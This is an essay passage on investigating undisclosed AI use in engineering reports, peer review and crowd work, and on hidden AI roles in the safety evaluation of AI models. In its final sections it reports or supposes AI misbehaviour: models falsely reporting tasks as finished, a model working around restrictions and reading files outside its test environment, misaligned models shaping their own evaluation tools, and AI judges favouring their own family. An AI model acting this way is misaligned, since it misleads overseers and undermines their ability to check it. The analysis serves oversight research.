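The law limits what investigators can see. In many countries, legal privilege lets people withhold confidential communications with their lawyers and material prepared mainly for litigation. A consultant who assessed a plant for a lawsuit may therefore refuse to hand over prompts that mention the legal strategy. Prompts can also contain patients' details or a client's trade secrets. Privacy law may prevent an employer from reading a person's whole chat history to investigate one report. A request limited to conversations about the plant, from the site visit to the signing of the report,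 is easier to justify and usually just as useful.

#### Why the logs miss personal accounts

An employer's log covers only the accounts that the employer manages. If an engineer opens a personal chatbot account on her phone, over the mobile network, the conversation passes through none of her employer's systems. On a work computer, the network log may show that she visited a chatbot's website at 9:40, but encryption normally hides what she typed. The AI company may have the conversation, though an outside investigator would usually need her consent or a legal order to get it. (An AI company that investigates its own staff may hold both sets of records.)

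An empty log therefore shows only that she didn't use the approved tool through her work account. She could still have used other tools. Enterprise and university versions made up a small share in the ICML survey, which suggests that such logs can miss a lot of AI use.

### Attribution lines in software

Software projects are unusually well suited to declaring AI use, because each change has its own description in the project's history. The Linux kernel is the core of an operating system that runs on servers, phones and industrial equipment. Its document *AI Coding Assistants* asks contributors to add the line "Assisted-by: LLM" to changes that an AI helped with. An AI may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies the right to submit the code. The person who submits a change has to review all AI-generated code in it and takes full responsibility.

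Until July 2026 the line also named the AI tool and model version. Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, removed both, arguing that they gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. The next day another developer, Jeff Layton, proposed dropping the line, partly because it was "not universally followed". Pinchart (2026), in *Re: [PATCH] Documentation*, replied that another kernel document still clearly asked contributors to disclose such tools, and later suggested adding a few words about the task, such as "generate some test cases". In the same thread, Stoakes (2026) quotes Pinchart's impression that most participants cared mainly about how someone had used the AI.

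The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* asks for most of what an investigator would want. Contributors should say which tools they used, which parts of the change the tools affected and how they tested the result. If most of the code came from a few prompts, they should include them. If the session was longer, they should summarise the prompts. Spelling corrections and automatic reformatting are exempt.

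Suppose a programmer maintains the software that starts the ammonia plant's fans when a gas detector exceeds its limit. To reduce false alarms that annoy the staff, she has an AI write a filter that ignores brief spikes. The filter waits for 30 seconds of high readings, so in a real leak the fans start 30 seconds late. If she discloses the AI's help only as "Assisted-by: LLM", a reviewer knows to be careful but not where to look. A note that the AI wrote the spike filter would lead the reviewer to the delay. The reviewer also needs to know who wrote the tests, because the same AI may have written a test that counts a 30-second delay as correct, and the faulty software would pass.

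Without the model's name, nobody could trace such a delay to other plants whose controllers contain code from the same model. Brauner's objection to advertising is reasonable for a public project, but a company could record the name and version privately.

A missing attribution line is weak evidence that a person wrote the code, especially when the project's developers say that not everyone adds one.

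### Questioning the author

Under the kernel guidelines, contributors should not submit anything they can't understand and defend. An investigator can apply the same standard to a hazard report by asking the engineer to explain a rating, repeat a calculation, or say why she chose one safeguard over another. It is also useful to ask how a rating would change under a different condition, because someone who worked out the original rating can usually work out the new one. If she rated a leak in the loading bay "unlikely", for example, the investigator can ask how she would rate it if the staff kept the outer door open in summer.

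The engineer should have her notes in front of her, since the interview isn't meant to test her memory. It should take place in person, because on a video call she could read out a chatbot's answers. The investigator should start with a neutral question about a suspicious source, such as "How did you find this article?", before revealing that it doesn't exist. Asking about a section that nobody suspects also helps, because if she struggles with that too, nerves or the passage of time may be the reason.

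An engineer who didn't use AI may still fail to explain a passage in an interview because a colleague wrote it, because they copied it from an old report, or because they forgot where the idea came from. These interviews have no established false positive rate, so an investigator can't treat a poor answer like a detector result with a known error rate.

A failed check matters whatever caused it. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis asked three editors of one of its journals to verify the references in an editorial they had co-written, and retracted it in November after their answers didn't resolve the concerns. Likewise, an engineer who can't explain her own ratings shouldn't have signed the report, even if she never used AI.

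A good answer shows that she understands the judgement now, but she may have learned it by studying the AI's answer the night before. That would satisfy Stefanacci, who asks only whether authors can defend their work, but not an owner who paid for an independent assessment.

### A report with two untraceable references

Suppose the owner of the ammonia plant hires a consultant to decide how many gas detectors the machinery room needs. The report recommends one, cites 40 sources and says that the consultant used no AI. A reference checker flags 21 of the sources. An afternoon of searching turns up 19 of them, mostly manuals and standards that the checker's databases don't include. The other two, a manufacturer's bulletin on relief valves and a journal article on where to put detectors, can't be traced.

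The owner phones the manufacturer, which withdrew the bulletin years ago but sends him a copy, which supports the report's claim. However, the cited article's DOI leads to a paper on fish farming, and another article occupies its pages in the journal. That article was the report's only support for having one detector. The owner should get another engineer to check the number of detectors right away, since the room may be unsafe whoever wrote the report.

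A search for chatbot phrases finds nothing, which tells him very little.

He then asks for the drafts, the edit history and the log of the consulting firm's approved AI tool. The log shows no use by the consultant that month. A draft from a week before delivery recommends two detectors. The edit history shows that 420 words were added in a single step at 23:10 on the last evening, including the citation of the nonexistent article and the recommendation of one detector. The pasted passage therefore changed the safety advice, but the history doesn't show where it came from.

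When the owner's second engineer interviews the consultant, the consultant easily explains the section on relief valves and works out what would change if the valves were larger. But he can't say why one detector is enough or how he found the article. He thinks he pasted the passage from a report he wrote for another client in 2021. That is possible, and he can support it without handing over his phone or chat history. The engineer should ask for the 2021 file, with the other client's confidential details removed, and check whether it contains the same passage and article.

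## Deciding an individual case

The consultant who recommended a single gas detector says he copied the passage from an old report, and the owner of the ammonia plant has to decide whether to believe him. Conference organisers face a similar decision when an AI-text detector flags a review. In both cases, the conclusion the evidence supports depends partly on how common the forbidden use is in general.

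Suppose a conference allows reviewers to polish their text with AI, and they do so for 30,000 of its 75,000 reviews (40%). The conference uses a detector with the rates that Saha and colleagues measured for Pangram. It flags 98.3% of fully AI-written reviews, 3.1% of polished ones and no purely human ones.

| | If 20% of reviews are fully AI-written | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-written reviews | 15,000 | 750 |
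| Of these, flagged | 14,745 | 737 |
| Polished reviews flagged | 930 | 930 |
| All flags | 15,675 | 1,667 |
| Share of flags that are right | 94% | 44% |

The detector is the same in both columns, but in the second column most of its flags fall on reviewers who followed the rules. Anyone judging a single flag therefore needs an estimate of the base rate for the same kind of people under the same rule. Such estimates can differ widely, as the three figures for ICML's ban did (1.5%, 22.5% and 48%). When they do, working out the answer for both a low and a high base rate is more honest than picking one.

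The 3.1% is uncertain too. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% of abstracts from 2013 to 2015 after an LLM had lightly edited them. At that rate, the conference would flag 19,200 polished reviews. Even if a fifth of all reviews were fully AI-written, only 43% of its flags would be right. The two studies used different texts and cut-offs, so neither rate necessarily applies to another conference.

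A detector's percentage isn't enough to decide a case. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that "98% AI-generated" could be a probability, the share of sentences that look like AI text, or a score rescaled to look like a percentage. Even if it is a probability, it is correct only for the base rate the detector's makers assumed.

### Combining evidence

The standard way to combine evidence is with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio states how many times likelier a piece of evidence is if the person broke the rule than if she didn't:

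odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a reviewer says she used AI only to polish her text, and 1 in 100 reviewers who say so had an AI write the whole review. The odds that an AI wrote her review start at 1 to 99. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 98.3 ÷ 3.1, or about 32, which raises the odds to 32 to 99, or a probability of 24%.

Suppose a second detector with the same error rates also flags the review. If the two detectors erred independently, the organisers could multiply the odds by 32 again and reach a probability of 91%. But detectors trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the second one flags 60% of the polished reviews that the first one wrongly flagged, its likelihood ratio is 98.3 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, and the probability rises from 24% to 34%.

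Detectors often made the same errors in the 2023 study of English exam essays by Liang and colleagues. Schnell reports that the study's seven detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the 91 essays on average, and that all seven flagged the same 18. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have flagged about three essays at most (0.613⁷ × 91). Those detectors are old, but results from two current ones should not count as independent evidence unless we know how often they err together on the kind of text in question.

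A negative result also has a likelihood ratio. In the harder tests by Saha and colleagues, the open detector Binoculars flagged only about 22% of fully AI-written reviews. If it does not flag a review, the odds that AI wrote the whole review fall by about a fifth.

Other kinds of evidence can overlap in the same way. Suppose the owner of the ammonia plant thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI wrote the consultant's recommendation, or odds of 1 to 4. These ratios are invented:

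- The nonexistent article is 10 times likelier if an AI wrote the passage, which raises the probability to 71%.
- The 420 words that appeared in one step are twice as likely, which raises it to 83%.
- The consultant's failure to explain the passage would be three times as likely if it stood alone, which would raise the probability to 94%.

However, someone who pasted a passage from a five-year-old report might also be unable to explain it, so once the owner knows about the paste, the poor answer adds little evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 3, the probability is 86%.

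Asking for the consultant's 2021 file is much more useful than running another detector, because the file could outweigh all the evidence above. If it is genuine and contains the same passage, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write the passage, since ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He would still have to explain the nonexistent article.

### The NeurIPS 2026 position papers

The position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026 required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral changes. The organisers rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) for breaking this rule. Another 123 (12.7%) faced rejection unless their authors showed that they had complied (NeurIPS blog post, 2026).

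Pangram divides a paper into windows of text, normally 250 to 350 words long. It flags a window if it estimates a probability above 75% that the text is AI-generated. A paper's score is the share of its windows that Pangram flags, so a score of 100% doesn't mean that an AI wrote every word.

Many flagged windows can be far stronger evidence than one. If a polished paper has ten windows, each with an independent 3.1% chance of a false flag, the chance that Pangram flags at least five is about 6 in a million. But if the author's style makes Pangram flag either all ten windows or none, the chance is 3.1%, and the extra windows add no evidence.

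Partial dependence can also cause many wrongful rejections. Suppose 2% of authors write in a style that makes the detector flag 70% of their polished windows, while it flags 1.7% of everyone else's. The average flag rate is still about 3.1%, but now nearly 2% of polished papers have at least half of their windows flagged. In a track with 969 submissions, up to 18 papers could be wrongly rejected.

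Saha and colleagues say that their findings need not contradict the NeurIPS decisions, but their short reviews provide no evidence on whether errors within a paper are independent.

The organisers reran Pangram with windows of about 100 words, so that a little AI text would not get a long passage flagged, and the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They also ran it, with the normal windows, on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing that took place before ChatGPT. All of them scored below 50%. This is good evidence that an author's natural style rarely gets most of a paper flagged, but it doesn't show how Pangram scores text that an author wrote and then polished with an LLM.

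The organisers had GPT-5.5 edit ten 100-word passages in various ways to test polishing. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permitted edits. Ten passages are too few to show much, because a detector that wrongly flags a quarter of such passages would still flag none of ten about 6% of the time.

The organisers then combined the scores with other evidence:

| Share of windows flagged | Other evidence | Outcome | Papers |
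|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had several solo submissions, at least one scoring this high, or had another paper rejected | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | The authors declared no AI use or made no declaration | Rejected | 22 |
| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors showed compliance | 123 |

The lower threshold for authors who declared no AI use is defensible, because they have ruled out polishing as an innocent explanation. It is harsher on authors who left the declaration blank because they thought copy-editing didn't count. Using an author's other submissions as evidence is riskier. If the author's style causes false positives, it will do so in every paper, so a second flagged paper may only repeat the first error.

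The most serious objection is to the appeals procedure. Authors could not appeal the 178 rejections under standard circumstances. Authors in the other group could appeal with a version history showing that they had developed the substance before using AI, that the AI had added no new substance, and that they had checked its edits. The policy, as the organisers reproduce it, had not told authors to keep such a history. An honest author who wrote in a program that saves only the latest version could do little to meet this demand.

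The organisers reply that the research community shouldn't have to separate responsible heavy users of AI from irresponsible ones. That is reasonable for a conference that receives hundreds of papers, if it announces the record-keeping requirement in advance. The argument would be weak coming from a licensing body, which has fewer cases and can do much more harm to each person.

### A fair procedure

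The *Casework note* from the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales, puts the burden of proving misconduct on the institution, not the student. The note concerns universities, but most of its advice would suit an audit firm or an engineering regulator just as well.

An investigator should first tell the person in writing which rule she may have broken, in which part of the work, and what the suspicion is based on. If the rules allow polishing with AI, "a detector found AI" does not identify a violation. Schnell describes a chain of separate inferences, each of which needs its own evidence: from the text's resemblance to AI output to its source, from its source to what the person did, and from what she did to whether she broke a rule.

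The person then needs to see that evidence, including the detector's report and any earlier work used for comparison. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, argue that nobody can rebut a bare score such as 0.87. They want the report to state what it tested, how often the test is wrong, and where it is unreliable. For example, it might give a 0.38 probability of forbidden drafting and state that the estimate is weak for reviews under 300 words.

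Interviewing the author can produce new evidence because, unlike a detector, an interviewer can ask follow-up questions. Nihar Shah tried this in August 2026 as an editor of the machine-learning journal TMLR, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. He invited authors to discuss ten papers that the journal was about to reject. Authors turned up for seven of the papers, and for three of those they couldn't answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for. All ten papers were rejected. Because Shah chose only papers that were already facing rejection, the trial doesn't show how often honest authors fail such an interview.

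Some people fail when questioned about their work, or appear to. In a complaint that the OIA upheld in 2025, an international student who had done badly in an oral examination said that a long delay since submission had affected their recall. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another student, who wrote in a second language and told a panel about looking up synonyms on Google. The panel treated that answer as a confession to paraphrasing with AI. An interviewer should therefore write down the exact answer and let the person correct the record before anyone interprets it.

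A person has to weigh the evidence on both sides, make the decision and give reasons for it. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a university that gave an autistic student zero for an essay after a detector flagged it. The panel had also compared the essay with the student's other work, but it had not properly considered the student's plans and notes, and it had kept some of the comparison evidence from the student. The ombudsman upheld the student's complaint, and the university found no misconduct when it reconsidered the case.

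Finally, someone who had no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. The university did not do this in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a New York case in which the judge annulled a finding against a first-year student. The detector Turnitin scored his essay as 100% AI-generated, while two detectors that his parents used gave 0%. The university's integrity officer ignored the 0% results and then ruled on the appeal of his own decision. The student also did not have an adviser of his choice, although the university's code promised one. Marber gave particular weight to an email in which the professor who had reported the student urged him to contest the finding.

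Newsday reports that Adelphi told the court the professor had also relied on the essay's content and his own experience. Marber didn't decide whether the student had used AI and didn't rule out detector evidence in general. The officer had to consider the results from the parents' detectors before deciding how much weight to give them, even though those detectors may have been poor.

In a Minnesota case that went the other way, a state appeals court upheld the expulsion of a doctoral student whose exam answers, according to faculty, showed signs of AI use (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*). The student denied using AI. According to the law firm LCW, the court in a related federal case found that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a chance to present evidence and an appeal. Courts in such cases mostly examine whether the institution followed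 its rules and had enough evidence, so their rulings are a better guide to procedure than to the accuracy of any detector.

### How much proof each consequence needs

The OIA expects universities to decide on the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. In the first column of the table of 75,000 reviews, a single flag makes misconduct 94% likely, which meets that standard. But a standard that seems fair in one case can harm many people when an institution applies it to thousands of cases with equally thin evidence. A conference that punished every flagged reviewer would punish 930 innocent people.

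One remedy is to require more than one kind of evidence. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal that instructors need evidence beyond a detector to meet the university's standard (*AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*). A student there had cleared herself after Turnitin flagged three of her assignments.

Another approach is to require a higher probability of guilt when the consequences are heavier. If wrongly ending a career is 19 times as bad as letting a guilty person keep one, the decision-maker should be at least 95% sure. At 95%, the expected harm of punishing an innocent person equals that of letting a guilty one go (5% × 19 = 95% × 1). Asking for someone's notes does so little harm that a 10% suspicion may justify it. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia propose a ladder of responses: no action, a request for clarification, a detailed disclosure request, a human investigation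 and a sanction. A detector's report alone would never justify a sanction.

For an engineer's hazard report, the scale might look like this:

| Consequence | Evidence that could justify it |
|---|---|
| Asking for notes and an explanation | One detector flag or one untraceable source |
| Asking for a fuller declaration or a redraft | An explanation that leaves out AI help the rules required her to declare, or a passage she can't support |
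| Refusing to pay for the report | Evidence of at least two kinds that makes a breach of contract more likely than not, after she has replied |
| Reporting her to the licensing body | Records or an admission that directly support a serious breach |
| Ending her career | Very strong evidence of deliberate concealment, tested at a hearing with an independent appeal |

A strict standard lets some careful concealers escape, although investigators can reduce that number by getting better records. A lower standard also catches more innocent people. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia illustrate this with 20,000 submissions, of which 1% break the rules. A detector that catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant authors accuses 160 guilty authors and 198 innocent ones. If the organisers loosen the threshold until the detector wrongly flags 5%, it accuses 990 innocent authors. Organisers should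 therefore choose the error rate they will tolerate before they see any cases.

An investigation can harm a person even if it clears them. Y94 (2025) reports that Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in 2024, about 90% of them involving AI. A senior official called these figures substantially overstated and said the university had dismissed about a quarter of referrals. One nursing student was under investigation for six months with her results withheld, which could have lost her a graduate job. An investigator should set a deadline and, where it is safe, let the person keep working during the investigation.

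### Whether to redo the work

The decision about the person is separate from the decision about the work. A finding of misconduct requires proof of what someone did, but a safety report may need to be redone just because nobody can rely on it any longer.

The second decision can therefore require action on weaker evidence. Suppose another engineer would charge $5,000 to review the number of gas detectors in the ammonia plant. The owner estimates that the review would prevent $100,000 of expected harm if an AI made the recommendation without a proper check. The review is worthwhile if the chance that this happened is above 5%. It would be unreasonable to report the consultant to his licensing body on a 5% chance, or to leave the room with one detector until a panel is 95% sure of his guilt.

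Courts also sometimes judge whether a report is reliable separately from who is to blame for its errors. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) describes a case in Washington state in which the court excluded an expert's report because its invented citations made the opinions inherently unreliable. The lawyer had admitted a role in preparing expert reports in the case, but the court could reject the report without first dividing the blame between her and the expert.

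An editor can do the same with a paper. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, says that three journals recently sent him largely AI-generated papers to review, with missing or incomplete disclosures. The editors wouldn't act on his complaints about disclosure, though he could still write a critical review. Munger was confident that he could recognise AI writing, but an editor who rejects a paper for its faults doesn't need to know whether Munger was right. The owner of the ammonia plant can't judge a hazard report this way as easily, because its worst fault may be a hazard it leaves out.

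Even with a low threshold, not every flag justifies starting again. An MBA student complained to the OIA that a detector had found AI text in their dissertation feedback, and asked for the work to be reconsidered. The university said the markers had used a set template and no AI, and the ombudsman didn't uphold the complaint. A template could easily make feedback sound generic. Marking the work again would also take time away from other students.

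How much to redo depends on what the AI may have affected. If it only polished a report, comparing the final wording with the engineer's draft may be enough. If it supplied one source, someone should check whether the conclusion still has support without that source. If it may have chosen the hazards or ratings, another engineer should repeat the assessment from the plant and the drawings, before seeing the original list and without using the same model.

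Speed also matters. Mealey's *Government Won't Get More Time To Respond To Expert Who Used AI* (2026) reports that a federal magistrate judge in Las Vegas refused to reopen the exchange of evidence over an expert who had used AI to improve his grammar. The government had known about the AI use for more than two months before asking for more time. A plant owner has more reason to hurry than a litigant, because ammonia can leak during the investigation. The owner should immediately tell the insurer and the fire service that the recommendation is under review and explain the doubt about the report, but should not accuse the consultant before the consultant has had a chance to respond.

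## Hidden AI contributions to the oversight of AI development

When a developer tests whether a new AI model is safe, that model may have an undisclosed role in building the test, running it or marking the answers. So may a closely related model that the same company trained in much the same way. In auditing, policing or peer review, by contrast, an AI that makes a hidden contribution usually has no special connection to the matter being examined.

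Hidden AI contributions to oversight can cause problems even if the model has no harmful goals. Suppose a model tends to report a job as finished when it has skipped the last check. If its training never treated that as a fault, the model may leave it out of the tests it writes and overlook it in the transcripts it grades. The same gap then affects the model's behaviour, the tests and the grades, so the results show no problem.

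Developers disclose some of this AI use in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. But unless someone recorded the AI use, even a developer's own staff may not know which results depend on it.

### Where an AI can enter a safety evaluation

| Step | What an AI might do | What readers can't see if nobody records it |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Write or debug the software that trains the model | An earlier model helped to shape the behaviour under test |
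| Test construction | Write the scenarios and scoring rules | Which dangers no person thought about |
| Running the test | Repair the test software or play the part of users | A score may depend on a repair, or on simulated people |
| Grading | Read the transcripts and score them | "No serious failures" means that a related model noticed none |
| Summarising | Choose which results and examples to show | Which results no person looked at |
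| Safety report | Draft or review the text | Whether the people who approved it formed its conclusions |
| Outside audit | Search the report for gaps | The auditor and the developer may have relied on the same model |
| Regulator's reading | Summarise the report | The official read only what the summary kept |

Mistakes in the early steps are hard to spot later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes an example. The security firm Gray Swan had tested earlier Claude models with and without "thinking", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Because a default setting had changed, some runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking, and previous system cards included the wrong labels. Nobody has suggested that an AI caused this mistake, but if one had, Gray Swan could have used a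 record of the AI's work to find which other settings to check.

Such mistakes are not rare. In its *Alignment Risk Update* for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

### What developers disclose

In its early 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that staff under time pressure had used the model extensively to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one with goals its developers didn't intend) could influence the tools meant to measure it, and that teams may "accept code changes they don't fully understand".

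Anthropic didn't think Opus 4.6's help in repairing evaluation tools posed a significant risk, because it believed its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. The second reason is partly circular, since the search for evidence presumably used some of the tools the model had helped repair. The first reason avoids that problem, but it is a general belief about training rather than a test result. The passage describing this work also doesn't identify which evaluations the model worked on, what it changed, or who checked the changes.

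The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, complained that most of the model's system card was "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". That may be fair for many of the individual scores, but people decided which safeguards the model needed. Three teams wrote up their findings, a separate internal team criticised them, and the chief executive and the officer responsible for the company's safety policy made the final decision.

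Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, called for independent evaluators with real authority. He credited Anthropic with publishing details that most companies wouldn't, but added that transparency is no substitute for oversight. A company that discloses its AI use therefore attracts criticism that a silent competitor avoids, and the same is true of an engineer who discloses hers.

By September 2026, AI was doing more of the evaluation, or at least Anthropic was describing it in more detail. One model, Claude Mythos 5, had three jobs in the assessment of its successor, Mythos 5.1:

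- **Investigator.** Mythos 5 and a variant with fewer safeguards probed the new model in about 4,100 sessions. They worked from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of which people had written.
- **Judge.** Mythos 5 read the sessions and scored them on several dozen measures, such as deceiving users or ignoring explicit limits.
- **Reviewer.** Mythos 5 compared a near-final draft of the card's section on alignment with discussions on many of the company's internal Slack channels.

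Anthropic published both the review prompt and the verdict. Mythos 5's review described the draft as an "accurate and unusually candid summary" but listed several omissions, including two further observations that staff had grouped with a published incident. Anthropic replied to each point, saying, for example, that it needed a third party's permission to describe those two observations.

The verdict ends with the statement that Mythos 5 is a different model from the ones under evaluation. This is true, but Mythos 5 had also produced many of the scores in the draft, so it was partly reviewing a report on its own scoring. Readers can work this out only because Anthropic named the model at each step. If the card had mentioned "an automated judge" and "an additional review" instead, they would probably have assumed the two checks were separate.

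OpenAI has described similar help as an achievement, writing in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* that its team used early versions of that coding model to debug the model's own training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results and evaluations. Ars Technica warned in *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) that headlines saying "Codex built itself" overstated the model's role. Google DeepMind announced in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models, had sped up part of the software that trains Gemini. Both statements come from product announcements, where companies wouldn't be expected to disclose who graded a safety test, so they don't show whether the two companies disclose more or less than Anthropic overall.

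AI does so much of the work that a complete account of its contributions is difficult. Claude now writes a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the company's August 2026 risk report. SiliconANGLE reports that researchers also use an unreleased model to write software and generate training data.

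### What AI help adds and what it costs

People couldn't do all of this by hand at the current pace. At 15 minutes per session, reading 4,100 sessions would take one person about 1,025 hours, or six months of full-time work, for each model. Many sessions would take longer, because a single session can contain dozens of conversations. Mowshowitz notes that new models arrive a month or two apart and that outside testers get only days.

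AI can also find faults that people would almost certainly miss. Anthropic's automated monitoring found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its responses inside the company. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a person would have to read about 30,000 random responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

Outside evaluators caught several recent incidents that Anthropic's internal evaluations did not, including one in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its test environment. This doesn't prove that AI judges were to blame, because Anthropic lists other weaknesses in its automated audit, such as limited coverage of very long tasks and of several AIs working together. Still, the incidents are a good reason not to treat a clean internal result as conclusive.

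A blind spot that the judge shares with the tested model would be hard to notice. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 transcripts. An unrelated judge might catch 80 of them, while a related one catches 50 because it classifies the rest as normal. The developer then reports a rate of 0.5% when the true rate is 1%. People who check 200 random transcripts would see about one of the 50 missed cases on average, but there is a 37% chance that they see none. People at Anthropic reviewed hundreds of transcripts for the September card. They selected the transcripts in several ways, which probably works better than picking at random, but a check of that size can easily miss rare failures.

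An AI judge may also favour models from its own family. Anthropic tests for this by telling a model that Claude wrote a transcript and seeing whether the grade changes. *Section 4b*, hugobowne's summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that the effect was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for some other Claude models. Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 to grade slightly more leniently when told that the author was Claude.

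A bonus that small matters little when a judge compares two Claude models, since both receive it. It matters more when the judge compares Claude with a competitor's model or applies a fixed pass mark. Hiding the author's name may not help, because in the study by Desai and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 could nearly always tell Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's texts apart.

The loss of human understanding is the slowest harm to develop. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the thresholds in the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous research ability, so the company relied mainly on staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. Such judgements become more important as models exceed the tests' thresholds. They are less reliable if staff have let the model write the tests, read the transcripts and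 explain the results, because the staff's impressions then come partly from the model.

### When the human data comes from AI

Developers also rely on outside workers. Anthropic hires crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. If these workers secretly get their answers from a chatbot, the developer records an AI's opinion as a person's.

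The first well-known evidence came from Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*. They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts. The task came from an earlier study of how information gets lost when people retell it, so it needed human summaries. A classifier trained for this task labelled 21 of the 46 summaries as AI-written, or 15 with a stricter threshold, giving an estimate of 33% to 46%. Keystroke records supported the result, since the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting. Because the study covered only 46 summaries, of a kind that chatbots write easily, it shows that the problem existed but not how common it was elsewhere.

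Later in 2023, some of the same researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a platform popular with academics. They estimated that about a third of workers used AI when given no instructions about it (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). In a second round with 720 workers, AI use fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when the researchers directly asked workers not to use it and showed the abstract as an image to prevent copying. Workers' own reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 workers with strong evidence of AI use admitted it.

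Estimates since then vary enormously:

| Study | Where and when | What it counted | Share with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West | Mechanical Turk, 2023 | Summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues | Prolific, 2023 | Summaries, no instructions about AI | about a third |
| Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts* | Prolific, 2025 | People with an AI-assisted written answer | under 10% |
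| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, 2025 | People with an AI-assisted written answer | over 80% |
| Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | Prolific, 2022–2026 | All kinds of submissions | 1% |

The platform clearly matters, since Xu and Malkin gave the same survey on both. The task matters too. Sehgal and colleagues have the best evidence for everyday studies, because they didn't need a detector. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with 712,930 submissions those users had made on Prolific. Although 68% had used ChatGPT for a study at least once, it helped with only 1% of submissions. The true figure could be higher, because three-quarters of them also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have.

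The 1% average is less reassuring for a small project because 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. A developer who hires ten raters could get one who uses a chatbot for everything. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, which leave no prose for a detector to examine. Workers also risked little by using AI, since Prolific's clients approved 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the visible instructions banned AI.

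*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of 100 researchers, 44 had seen AI-generated answers, and six of those 44 had included them without special treatment.

#### Effects on baselines and danger tests

Hidden AI use can make a dangerous model look safer. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a hazardous task with the model's help and a control group attempts it without. Suppose the first group averages 50 points and the control group would average 30, so the true uplift is 20. If a quarter of the control group secretly use an equally good AI, their group averages 35 and the measured uplift falls to 15:

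measured uplift = true uplift × (1 − share of the control group using AI)

A simulation that Sehgal and colleagues cite fits this formula. With 10% of participants using AI, an effect of 0.40 standard deviations shrank to 0.36. At 1%, the loss would be too small to matter. But Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use in longer and better-paid studies, and an uplift trial is likely to be long and well paid.

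Human baselines have the same weakness. If people average 60% on a test alone and 90% with AI, and a fifth of them secretly use AI, the measured human baseline is 66%. A model that scores 66% then appears to match unaided people when it is six points better.

Preventing people from using AI can also lower the quality of the data. Prolific workers who had been asked directly not to use AI kept fewer of the essential keywords in their summaries, and blocking copy and paste made answers on Mechanical Turk worse. For an important baseline, testing people in a supervised room is probably safest. Replacing them with simulated people avoids secret chatbot use, but the results may not apply to real people. In Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign, Claude played the targets. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because success against simulated users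 doesn't show that real people would change their minds.

### Outside auditors and the law

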